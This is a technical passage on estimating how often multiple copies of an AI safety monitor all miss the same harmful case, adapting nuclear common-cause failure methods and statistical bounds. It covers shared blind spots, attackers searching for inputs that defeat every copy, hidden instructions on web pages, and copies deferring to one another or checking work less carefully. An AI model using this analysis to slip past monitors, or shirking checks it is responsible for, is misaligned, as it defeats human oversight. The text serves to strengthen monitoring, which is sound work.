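Suppose the three monitors from the earlier examples, which each miss 5% of harmful cases, have a ρ of 0.74. This value is only illustrative, because it comes from models that were writing programs, not from monitors. Two copies then both miss a case with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q) = 0.0025 + 0.0352 = 0.0377

The beta-binomial parameters are a = 0.0176 and b = 0.334. If two copies have missed a case, the third misses it with probability (a + 2)/(a + b + 2), or 86%. All three miss 3.23% of cases, compared with 0.0125% if their misses were independent. Adding two more copies as monitors catches only about a third of the cases the first one misses.

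Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the expected results are:

| Copies that miss the case | Cases | Alpha factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 931 | |
| Exactly one | 21 | 0.30 |
| Exactly two | 16 | 0.23 |
| All three | 32 | 0.47 |

Putting these counts into the moment estimators recovers q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.74. Only 69 of the 1,000 cases involve a miss, so the estimate of α₃ is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.58. Running the second and third copies only on cases that the first one missed could save money, but that would be a staggered test, and the share of failures involving all three copies would appear to be 65% instead of 47%.

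For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0107 in a group of two. The matching figure for two copies is the 0.0377 probability that both miss divided by the 0.0624 probability that at least one does, which is 0.60, or 56 times as high. Some of this difference arises because analysts try to count joint pump failures only when they have a shared cause, whereas the figure for copies includes coincidences. Two independent monitors would have an α₂ of 0.026 through coincidence alone, which is more than twice the pumps' figure but far below 0.60.

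### How far a measured correlation carries over

ρ depends on the sampling temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, a copy gives nearly the same answer every time, so W approaches zero and ρ approaches one. For the AI essay markers in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the model, but the markers' average severity hardly changed. An operator who changes the temperature could therefore alter ρ considerably without noticing any change in a monitor's average scores.

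*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar effect. The standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores for the same response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two measures of inconsistency hardly changed for two Qwen3 judges between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. But those measures are averages over a whole test set, so they could stay level even if individual verdicts changed more from run to run. It is safest to measure ρ at the temperature the monitors will use in service.

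The mix of cases matters just as much. In the earlier example, where a tenth of harmful cases are hard and each copy misses half of those, ρ is 0.47 over all cases. Among the hard cases alone it is zero, because they all have the same miss rate. An experimenter who tests only difficult cases could therefore get a very different ρ from one who tests the same copies on a typical day's traffic.

Changing the model can raise or lower ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-5 with web search had a higher ρ than GPT-4o with web search on all three difficulty levels of GAIA. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 had a lower ρ, 0.50 compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more accurate on both tests.

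Even measurements at similar failure rates disagree. In Bay and Yearick's data, the larger Llama 3 model failed about 7% of its attempts at school mathematics problems and had a ρ of 0.41. In Zhang and Martinez's data, a Gemma 4 judge with 26 billion parameters was wrong in about 5% of its judgements and had a ρ of 0.88. Applying each value to monitors with a 5% miss rate gives:

| Source of ρ | ρ | Two copies both miss | All three miss | Effective votes of three |
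|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 0 | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 3 |
| Llama 3 on mathematics | 0.41 | 2.20% | 1.32% | 1.65 |
| Median for programming | 0.74 | 3.77% | 3.23% | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 as a judge | 0.88 | 4.43% | 4.16% | 1.09 |

The three measured values imply that all three monitors miss the same case at a rate between 1.3% and 4.2%. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the rate for independent copies.

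These experiments don't measure ρ for much rarer failures. Suppose each copy misses one harmful case in 10,000. Then ρ is zero if the misses are random slips that could happen on any case, and one if every copy misses the same cases because they contain a certain phrase. Either is possible for a model whose more common failures have a ρ of 0.74. To find out which is closer, an experimenter would need about a million harmful cases to see 100 misses by any one copy.

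## Extending the estimate to thousands of copies

The calculations so far concern two or three copies, but a developer may run thousands, and many of them can meet the same case. For example, every agent in a fleet might open the same web page with hidden instructions. The all-fail rate, P_N, is the share of cases on which all N copies fail. If one alarm is enough to block an action, P_N is the miss rate of the whole group. No other voting rule has a lower miss rate, because a case that every copy misses raises no alarm. A test with two or three copies leaves the value of P_N for a thousand copies almost completely undetermined.

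### Pairs do not determine the all-fail rate

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with three models. Each model is wrong half of the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. Chen gives two joint distributions that fit these rates, shown here with the independent case between them:

| | None wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong |
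|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors come in twos | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Errors come in ones or threes | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the top row, exactly two of the three models are wrong with probability 3/4. A given model is one of those two with probability 2/3, so it is wrong with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. A given pair is the wrong pair with probability 1/3, so both its models are wrong with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. In the bottom row, exactly one model is wrong with probability 3/4, and all three are wrong with probability 1/4. A given model is therefore wrong with probability 1/3 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and two given models are both wrong only when all three are, which again has probability 1/4. Testing only one or two models can't distinguish the rows, even though the rate at which all three fail together is zero in the top row and 25% in the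 bottom row.

Copies of one model cannot behave quite like this if they fail independently once the case is fixed, as repeated runs very nearly do. Zero correlation between such copies means that every case is equally hard, so their failures really are independent. A positive correlation leaves much more room. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of harmful cases and two monitors both miss 3.77%, the pair rate that follows from the ρ of 0.74 borrowed from the programming tests. Four quite different descriptions fit both numbers:

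- Common shock: 3.75% of cases defeat every copy, and each copy independently misses 1.3% of the rest.
- Common load: difficulty follows a normal distribution, as in the two-parameter model for valves.
- Beta-binomial: as before, with a = 0.0176 and b = 0.334.
- Partly hard cases: each copy misses 75% of a hard 6.6% of cases and never misses the rest.

| Copies | Common shock | Common load | Beta-binomial | Partly hard cases |
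|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.77% | 3.77% | 3.77% | 3.77% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 3.25% | 3.23% | 2.84% |
| 10 | 3.75% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.39% |
| 100 | 3.75% | 1.3% | 0.97% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.75% | 0.85% | 0.45% | practically 0 |

The outer columns give the extreme all-fail rates possible with the same single and pair rates, as long as copies fail independently on a given case. The common load and beta-binomial models give all-fail rates that differ by nearly a factor of two at a thousand copies. At three copies, their rates differ by only about 0.02 percentage points, so an experimenter would need millions of test cases to tell the models apart with three copies.

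Even if the triple rate is measured too, the all-fail rate for a thousand copies remains uncertain. Suppose a test finds that three monitors all miss the same 3.23% of cases, exactly as the beta-binomial predicts. The rate for a thousand copies could still be anything from practically zero to 2.8%. It would be practically zero if each copy misses 86% of a hard 5.1% of cases and 0.65% of the others. It would be 2.8% if every copy misses the same 2.8% of cases, each copy misses 43% of a further 5.0%, and no copy misses any of the rest. Both patterns give exactly the same results for one, two and three copies.

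### Why the hardest cases decide

Let p be the chance that a single copy fails on a particular case. All N copies then fail on that case with probability pᴺ, and the all-fail rate is the average over cases:

P_N = E[pᴺ]

With thousands of copies, only the hardest cases contribute much to the all-fail rate. If each copy misses a case with probability p = 0.99, ten copies all miss it 90% of the time, but a thousand copies all miss it 0.004% of the time. At p = 0.999, a thousand copies all miss it 37% of the time. The all-fail rate for a thousand copies is therefore roughly the share of cases with p above 0.999. Three runs per case provide almost no information about that share, because three copies all miss a case 97% of the time when p is 0.99 and 99.97% of the time when p is 0.9999.

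The same distribution of p gives the chance that any other fraction of a fleet fails. In a large fleet, the fraction of copies that fail on a case is close to p, so more than half of them fail on about as many cases as have p above one half. For the four descriptions of the monitors, the shares of cases are:

| Share of a large fleet that misses the case | Common shock | Common load | Beta-binomial | Partly hard cases |
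|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| More than 90% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0 |
| More than 99% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0 |
| More than 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0 |

Extrapolation is much more reliable for the failure of a majority of copies than for the failure of the whole fleet. The models' estimates range from 3.7% to 6.6% for a majority failing, and from zero to 3.7% for nearly every copy failing. An operator can therefore get a usable estimate from a small test of how often a malicious page would mislead most of a fleet, but not of how often at least one copy in a thousand would notice the page.

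Under the beta-binomial model, each tenfold increase in the number of copies cuts the all-fail rate, P_N, by slightly more than half, however many copies there already are. This decline comes from the shape of the Beta distribution near p = 1, where a test with three copies provides little data. Whether any cases have a p of exactly 1 is partly a matter of definition. Random sampling gives even unlikely answers some chance, so a model might catch its worst case once in a hundred thousand attempts. A thousand copies would still all miss that case 99% of the time. At a sampling temperature of zero, p is close to 0 or 1 on every case, and P_N stays near 5% however many copies run.

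### Bounds from a modest test

Adding a copy cannot turn a partial failure into a failure of the whole group, so P_N, the rate at which all N copies fail together, cannot rise with N. The rate measured on ten copies is therefore an upper limit for any larger group facing the same mix of cases.

Suppose an operator runs ten copies on each of 1,000 harmful cases, and all ten miss 21 of them. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows for the luck of which cases were in the test. With k all-fail cases out of n, the upper limit u of a 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

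Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) uʲ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

The lower limit is the rate at which k or more misses would have only a 2.5% chance. For 21 misses out of 1,000, the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.2%, so a thousand copies would all miss the same case in at most about 3.2% of such cases. The result would also count against two of the four descriptions, because for ten copies the common-shock model predicts 3.75% and the model with partly hard cases predicts 0.39%, both outside this interval.

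This method needs no assumption about how the copies depend on each other, because it counts each case once, by whether every copy failed. It does assume that the cases are independent draws from the traffic that matters. If a tester wrote 1,000 variations on 50 attacks, the effective sample size could be closer to 50.

Chen uses the lower limit on P_N, whereas a safety argument needs the upper limit. A voting or routing scheme that always returns one of its models' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − P_N. The lower limit can therefore be used to estimate, before building such a scheme, the most it could gain. For the monitors, no voting rule for these ten copies is likely to bring the miss rate below 1.3%.

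The results for ten copies also set a lower limit on how often larger groups all fail together, but this limit soon becomes too low to be useful. Each miss is evidence that a case is hard, so the chance that the next copy also misses never falls as misses accumulate. Under the beta-binomial model, all ten copies miss 2.1% of cases, and the tenth copy misses 96.4% of the cases that the first nine missed. All copies in a group of a hundred must therefore miss at least 2.1% × 0.964⁹⁰, or about 0.08%, of cases. For a thousand copies, the limit is practically zero.

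The operator can measure the all-fail rate for a thousand copies directly by running them one at a time on each case and stopping as soon as one catches it. Most cases need only one run. For 1,000 cases, this takes about 7,700 runs if the beta-binomial model is right and about 38,500 if the common-shock model is right, compared with a million if every copy runs on every case. Stopping early does not distort the all-fail rate, which depends only on whether any copy succeeded, but it would distort alpha factors.

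About four or five of the 1,000 cases would defeat every copy under the beta-binomial model and about 37 under the common-shock model, so the test would easily distinguish the two models. If the count were four, the exact confidence interval for the all-fail rate would be 0.1% to 1.0%. Reviewers could then read all four cases to find what they have in common and check that they are harmful. A wrong label makes every copy appear to fail, so a few wrong labels are enough to keep the measured all-fail rate from approaching zero as copies are added.

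### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen's main measurements cover 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, or 5.2% (exact confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, and all the other models also failed nearly a third of the problems it got wrong.

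To see whether pairwise data would have predicted this, Chen used a copula, a rule for combining separate failure rates into one joint distribution. In the Gaussian copula, each model has a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a normal distribution, and is counted as wrong if the score falls below a cut-off set to match its failure rate. Correlation between the hidden scores makes models fail together. In the simplest version, every score is the sum of a shared part and the model's own noise, which is the same as the common load model.

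Hidden scores are more strongly correlated than right-or-wrong answers. Chen estimated an average correlation of 0.78 for the scores and 0.53 for the answers. Using 0.53 in the copula by mistake, as Chen did in an earlier version of the analysis, gives a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16% and makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. For the monitors, a ρ of 0.74 between failures corresponds to about 0.95 between hidden scores.

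With the right correlation, the copula predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of problems. The observed rate is about 2.5 times that (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). More flexible copulas do little better. One with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs predicts 2.3%, but Chen had to adjust the estimated correlations to make them mutually consistent. This lowered their average to 0.74. A Clayton copula, which links failures more tightly than successes, predicts 2.6%.

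The gap grows with the size of the pool. Chen drew random subsets of the models and found that prediction and observation agreed for pairs, as they must, but the ratio between them rose steadily to a median of 2.5 for the full pool. If no model can solve some of the problems, the all-fail rate levels off at the share of such problems, whereas the Gaussian copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero. The table for the monitors shows the same pattern, with the common-shock rate 1.2 times the common-load rate at three copies, 1.7 times at ten and 4.4 times at a thousand.

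Chen concludes that there is a core of problems that no pairwise statistic can reveal. That is plausible, but 17 problems that all 67 models failed cannot show whether the rate has levelled off or is only falling more slowly than the copula predicts. Grading errors are another possible explanation, since the best score of 83.6% is low for leading models on this benchmark. An error in the answer key, or an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer because of its form, would mark all 67 models wrong at once. Checking the 17 problems by hand would show how much of the gap comes from grading errors.

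The other tests point the same way, with even fewer events:

| Task | Models | All wrong | Rate and 95% interval | Observed rate ÷ simplest copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 |
| Science questions, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | not given |
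| Science questions, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–2.8%) | not given |

The ratio of 8.3 overstates the difference between the two mathematics sets because the models' scores were less correlated on the harder set, which lowered the prediction. At the same correlation, the ratio would be 3.3. The programming result is less open to doubts about grading, since Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, but the result is based on just five problems.

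### How the answer format hides shared failures

The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Chen asked them again without the answer options and had five language models vote on whether each free response was correct. On the models and questions common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. When the options were given, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model got the same 19 of the 79 questions wrong if all five judges had to accept an answer, or the same three if one judge was enough.

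Guessing explains much of the difference. On a question with four options, 18 models that guess at random all miss only 0.6% of the time, and 52 models practically never do. Finding no question among 130 that every model missed therefore does not show that some model knew the answer to each, since a model may have guessed correctly.

A limited set of answers protects a group only if its members' answers vary when they can't identify the right one. When a monitor that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" detects nothing suspicious, it answers "harmless" rather than choosing at random, and so do its copies. The nine judges described earlier also chose from fixed categories, and they were all wrong at once on 5.1% of items. Repeated runs can measure whether copies vary their answers in such cases.

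### What carries over to identical copies

The exact interval and the argument about pairs apply to copies of one model as well as to different models, but Chen's figures of 5.2% and 2.5 don't carry over to copies because the correlations differ. In Chen's voting test on models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models.

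If runs on any given problem are independent, Hölder's inequality implies that the all-fail rate for 67 different models cannot exceed the average, over those models, of the all-fail rate for 67 copies of each. Chen's 5.2% is therefore an estimate of a lower bound on that average for the same problems. The average includes weak models, which fail often, so the rate for copies of the best model could be lower than 5.2%.

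The all-fail rate also falls for different reasons as groups of copies and groups of different models grow. Another model may have knowledge that the rest lack, while another copy only adds another random draw. For copies, the all-fail rate depends on how often the model would succeed over many attempts at the same case, which its operator can measure without access to any other model. Different models can each have their own strengths and weaknesses, so ten of them provide less information about an eleventh than ten copies provide about another copy.

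### How engineers treat large groups

The basic parameter, Greek-letter and alpha-factor models are impractical for large groups because they have a separate event for every set of components that can fail together, or 2ⁿ − 1 events for n components. Fourteen components have 16,383 events, and for a thousand components the number of events has 302 digits.

*Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (Tyrväinen and Björkman, 2024) analyzes the control electronics of a simplified reactor. The design had 28 units that pass start signals to seven safety systems, in two groups of 14. Failures generally had to occur in both groups to disable a system, so the analysts had to combine each of 16,383 events in one group with each of 16,383 in the other. Their risk model could not handle that many combinations, so they wrote a separate script to evaluate all 268,402,689. They found that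 losing all seven systems was more than twice as likely as losing any particular three.

The alpha factors recommended for the study only covered groups of up to 16 components. For groups of 20 and 28, Tyrväinen and Björkman used a modified beta-factor model, in which one component can belong to several nested groups. For the group of 28, they used a checklist to assign 3.9% of a component's failure probability to causes shared by a pair, 2.1% to causes shared by four components and 0.6% to causes shared by all 28. Analysts could nest copies of a model in the same way, with those that share a prompt inside the larger group that shares the weights. But for copies, the largest group might well have the largest share, because all copies have the same weights and the weights may cause most of the shared failures.

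The common load model avoids the combinations altogether. In its earlier notation, with f for the load and F for the resistance, the probability that exactly k of n components fail is a single integral:

C(n, k) ∫ f(x) F(x)ᵏ [1 − F(x)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx

Mankamo reports using the integral for groups of up to about 160 control rods. An alternative is to calculate the probability that a specified set of components all fail, for each size of set, and then add and subtract these probabilities. But beyond 20 or 30 components, rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can be larger than the answer. The integral avoids this problem because it has only positive terms, and it also works for a thousand copies with a Beta distribution in place of the load.

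The effect of a joint failure can depend on which copies fail as well as how many. Neighbouring control rods that fail together affect the reactor much more than the same number scattered across the core, so Mankamo's failure criterion includes both a critical cluster of adjacent rods and a total number. Similarly, five failed copies that were all guarding the same system may matter more than fifty spread over fifty companies.

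Mankamo's second distribution, for extreme loads, proved useful beyond the valves. In his experience, every set of component data with enough statistics has shown a distinct extreme part. A single normal distribution of difficulty underestimates large failures of both valves and language models, even though the two have little in common. But Mankamo also warns that it can be unrealistically pessimistic to assume that every complete failure of a small group would have disabled a larger one.

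Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, compare six failure models that agree exactly on every pair of components. They set each model to the same pairwise beta factor, meaning the share of a component's failure rate that comes from events that also disable a given other component. They then calculated how many of 30 components fail, on average, in the first failure event:

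| Pairwise beta factor | Lowest average among the six models | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

The average number of components lost in the first failure is lowest in the lethal-shock model, where components fail either singly or all at once, and highest in the binomial failure rate model, where each shock disables a random selection. For a thousand components and a pairwise beta factor of 5%, the formulas of Lagos and Ávila give averages of 1.05 and 50. Yet the lethal-shock model is the one in which a single event can realistically disable all thousand. That happens in about one in 19,000 first failures, whereas a shock that hits each component with a 5% chance would practically never disable them all.

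## Conditions under which the estimates stop holding

All the estimates so far assume that copies will keep failing as they did in the records or tests. Nuclear engineers had to question that assumption when computers replaced analogue controls in reactor safety systems, because redundant channels then ran identical software. This is the nearest engineering precedent for copies of an AI model, and specialists still disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of such failures.

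### Identical software in redundant channels

A typical reactor protection system has four separate channels, each with its own sensors and processors, and shuts the reactor down if enough of them detect a reading outside its limits. Separating the channels protects the system from a fire or a worn part, but not from a mistake in their shared program, which is present in every channel from the first day.

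EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the American power industry's research institute, explains how digital channels fail together. A fault stays dormant until a particular condition activates it, and the software then does what its code specifies rather than what the designer intended. Suppose four channels run the same program, which mishandles one rare combination of pressure and temperature. When the reactor reaches that combination, all four read nearly the same values and fail together, and a fifth would too. Corrosion and wear, by contrast, usually develop slowly enough for maintenance staff to find them before they disable a whole group.

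A common-cause failure requires identical components, a fault they all contain, and a condition that activates the fault in several of them before anyone can repair the first. Separate sensors affect only the third requirement, by making it less likely that all the channels meet the condition at once.

Control software either always fails or never fails on a given input, so channels with the same input have a ρ of 1 in the terms used for AI monitors. Copies of a model that sample their answers may fail on the same input only some of the time, so an extra copy sometimes helps where an extra channel would not.

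EPRI adds that many digital failures come from the specification, not the code, often because nobody anticipated some abnormal condition. A monitor's instructions can have the same defect. If they leave out a type of harm, every copy can follow them correctly and still let that harm through.

### The dispute over quantifying it

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a way to estimate these failures. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, applied it to a four-channel system with eight processors that compare sensor readings with limits. All eight run the same program, and the two in each channel also share sensors. The modified model lets a processor belong to both groups and gives each group its own beta factor. Whatever remains is independent:

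Q_I = (1 − β₁ − β₂)q

| What the cause disables | Share of hardware failures | Share of software failures |
|---|---|---|
| One processor only | 0.832 | 0.003 |
| Both processors in a channel | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |

Because failure records were too scarce, Shorthill and colleagues estimated these shares with an adapted version of Humphreys's checklist. They raised its upper limit from 0.30 to 0.999 and gave the most weight to the diversity of the software and the similarity of its inputs. The software value is higher for a channel than for all eight processors only because the two processors in a channel share one set of sensors, while the eight have four sets between them.

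The checklist scores do not always match how failures happen. The case study also includes processors that vote on the channels' signals. These run the same software on the same inputs, so a design fault should disable all of them. Yet their β is only 0.568, which means the other 43% of their software failures are counted as independent, because identical software and identical inputs can add at most 0.48 to the score. This error is less than a factor of two, since β cannot exceed 1. The study's value for q, 187 in a million, could be wrong by much more, as it comes from a separate method that relies partly on estimates of human error.

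American nuclear regulators do not accept such numbers as grounds for leaving out a backup. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a policy paper by the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dorman (2022) argued that there was too little experience to give confidence in any probability for these failures. For the systems most important to safety, the staff would therefore not approve a case that relied on design techniques to make the failure less likely.

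Bounding analysis replaces the estimate with a deliberately pessimistic value. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for reviewing digital safety systems, describes a version that sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and recalculates the risk to the plant. The failure counts as insignificant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per year. Applicants may use a probability below 1 if they can justify it as conservative.

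If the failure is significant, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires the applicant to show that other protective measures are adequate or to provide a diverse backup. The backup can be a different system or a manual action, as long as the same cause is unlikely to disable it.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents the laboratory's case against relying on the pessimistic value alone. Assuming a probability of 1 can hide the safety gained by replacing old analogue equipment and lead plants to pay for diversity against failures that hardly affect their overall risk. The paper also acknowledges that there is no agreed method for modelling software reliability in nuclear plants.

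Engineers and risk analysts disagree partly about what a probability describes. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which Idaho National Laboratory prepared, reports that engineers generally regard design errors as unquantifiable. In their view, such an error is certain to cause failure once its trigger occurs, and data from other designs provide no information about it. Risk analysts reply that they can still use data, models and expert judgement to estimate how likely the failure is.

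Both can be right, because if a trigger occurs on one demand in 10,000, all the channels fail on one demand in 10,000, even though no individual failure is random. In practice, nobody knows which defects remain or how often their triggers occur. A more recent EPRI proposal would provisionally set the shared fraction at 0.05, based on pooled data, once a plant has shown that it has dealt with systematic errors and modelled the known dependencies separately. That is about a tenth of the laboratory's figures for software, although EPRI's figure covers digital components in general.

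In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) summarise a search for data that could narrow this range. Of 1,580 event reports that plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved digital controls, and 20 of those were related to software. A broader industry database yielded 636 possible digital failures since 1997, but the cause was unknown for 61% of the software-related events and 89% of the hardware-related ones.

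The records also did not consistently identify the device, the number of such devices in service, their hours of operation or the number of demands. Analysts therefore cannot calculate q from them in the usual way, and when causes are unknown, they cannot tell whether two failures had the same cause. Liu and colleagues recommend against forcing all digital failures into one model built for hardware. For example, if one digital fault disables several different plant systems, they would represent that dependency explicitly instead of including it in β.

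Developers of AI models can avoid most of these gaps by keeping logs and rerunning cases. For ordinary errors on a known range of cases, the quantitative approach therefore has a much better basis than it does in nuclear plants. But the approach depends on several assumptions, and where they are wrong, more data of the same kind will not always correct the estimates.

### Failures too rare to test for

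If the copies never all fail together in n independent cases, the exact binomial method described earlier gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the joint failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show that at most one harmful case in a million gets past all three of its monitors, an operator therefore needs about three million judged cases without a joint failure. If there is one joint failure, the operator needs 4.7 million. If a reviewer took one minute to confirm each case, three million cases would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

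Butler and Finelli made this argument about software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Three billion hours of testing would take one computer over 340,000 years. They also rejected the shortcut of measuring moderate failure rates for several separately written programs and multiplying them together, because at such low rates, confirming that the programs fail independently takes as much testing as the shortcut would save.

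Multiplying monitors' miss rates underestimates how often they all miss the same case if they share a blind spot. Five monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases would all miss about 0.3 in a million if their misses were independent. A shared blind spot affecting ten in a million would make that estimate more than thirty times too low, yet a test with 10,000 harmful cases would have a 90% chance of including none of the affected cases.

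Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no information about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of seeing it run that long again. Similarly, if monitors handle 10,000 cases without a joint failure, the odds are about even that they will handle the next 10,000 without one.

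After n clean test cases, the data alone cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. More selective testing can sometimes support a lower rate. Suppose an operator has good reason to think that only 1% of harmful cases, all of an identifiable kind, could defeat every copy. Then 30,000 clean cases of that kind limit the overall rate to 1% of 3/30,000, or one in a million. But the operator needs separate evidence that the other 99% could not defeat every copy, and the limit does not hold if that assumption is wrong.

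### A changed mix of cases

A joint failure rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. In the earlier example of plain and disguised cases, raising the share of disguised ones from 10% to 30% made the old β too low. An operator who has measured each type separately can avoid this error by recalculating the average with the new shares:

P_N = w₁P_N(1) + w₂P_N(2) + …

Here w₁ is the share of cases that are type 1, and P_N(1) is the rate at which all N copies fail on that type. In the example, three copies almost never all miss a plain case, but they all miss 16.6% of disguised ones. The operator can therefore calculate the overall rate for a new mix of cases without running new tests. It is 1.7% when a tenth of cases are disguised and 5.0% when three tenths are.

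To use the formula, the operator has to notice the change. Split votes give some warning. In the example, they rise from 9% of harmful cases before the change to 16% after it. But if all the new cases were the kind that every copy misses, split votes would become a smaller share of harmful cases while the joint failure rate rose. The operator could find these missed cases only by carefully reviewing cases that raised no alarm, most of which are harmless in live traffic.

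The formula also does not account for types of cases that nobody has tested. EPRI recommends designing control systems so that they rarely meet unexpected conditions. An operator of monitors has less control over the inputs they receive, but can send any that look unlike the test cases to a person or some other check, instead of relying on a rate measured on different inputs.

### Updates that make old data obsolete

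*Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure* (Garcia) describes a framework that regulators from several countries are developing. The framework calls for a review of every change to a digital safety system, and for a review of the analyses too if the change could affect common-cause failures. One of its examples is a revised device that keeps its model number but contains software for the first time. An AI model can likewise keep its name while its developer changes the weights, the system prompt or the serving software.

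Frequent updates limit how low a rate of joint failure an operator can demonstrate. An operator who judges 1,000 harmful cases a day and receives a new version every 30 days can collect at most 30,000 cases per version. Even if no case defeats every copy, the upper limit on the joint failure rate cannot fall below one in 10,000. Counting each result from earlier versions as a fraction of a case would lower the limit, but there is no standard way to choose the fraction, because a small change to a prompt can matter more than a large change to the weights.

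Operators do not always hear about changes, so it helps to rerun a fixed set of cases regularly. Cases that about half of the copies miss are the most sensitive. With 100 such cases and five runs of each, a shift of ten percentage points in the average miss rate would usually show up. A new blind spot could easily go undetected, because it may affect none of the chosen cases.

Rerunning a test is also misleading if the developer used the same cases to improve the model. Suppose every copy of the old version failed on 32 of 1,000 test cases, and the developer trained the new version until it got all 32 right. The count of joint failures is now zero, but the 3/n bound does not apply because the test cases are no longer a random sample of the cases the new version will handle. The operator needs fresh cases to estimate the new version's joint failure rate.

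### Inputs chosen to exploit a shared weakness

The average rate at which copies fail together on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often they will fail against someone looking for cases that defeat every copy. Suppose one harmful case in a thousand does so. A person who tries 1,000 different cases at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one. By reusing it, they can make every copy fail each time, even though the rate over ordinary cases is still 0.1%.

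Identical copies make it easier for an attacker to find an input that defeats all of them, because an input that reliably defeats one copy is likely to defeat the others. The attacker may be able to practise on the same model elsewhere without alerting the operator. Garcia lists cyber threats among the causes of common-cause failure and notes that they change continuously, so a single analysis at the design stage cannot cover them.

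Warning signs include many slight variations on one input and the same joint failure occurring repeatedly. Operators can limit how many attempts each user gets and investigate inputs that only some copies flagged, since these may be steps towards an input that no copy flags. They can also ask skilled testers to search for joint failures and record how much effort the search takes.

The result of such a search applies only to testers with similar skill, time and access. If ten teams each search for a week and none succeeds, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that a comparable team would succeed less than 26% of the time. This bound is far too weak to support a claim of one in a million. Against a determined adversary, it is safer to assume, as the regulators do, that the shared weakness exists and that someone will find it.

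### Copies that influence each other

The beta-binomial and common load models assume that copies fail independently once the case is fixed. This is reasonable only when the copies don't see each other's answers. EPRI treats the spread of failure through communication links as a separate category. Channels exchange data for purposes such as checking one another's readings, but a faulty channel can send wrong values that make the others fail too.

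Suppose again that a tenth of harmful cases are hard, and that each copy misses half of the hard cases and catches all the others. If three monitors judge separately, 1.25% of harmful cases get past all three. Now suppose the second and third monitors see the first one's verdict, adopt it 80% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. If the first misses a hard case, each of the others misses it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.05% of harmful cases, more than three times as many as before. Each monitor still misses 5% overall, so an operator who tracked only individual miss rates would see no change.

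Working in a team could also change how well each agent does its job. For example, agents might check their work less carefully when others are there to catch mistakes, or leave a problem for another agent to report. Making one agent explicitly responsible for safety might counter this, but an operator would have to test whether it did.

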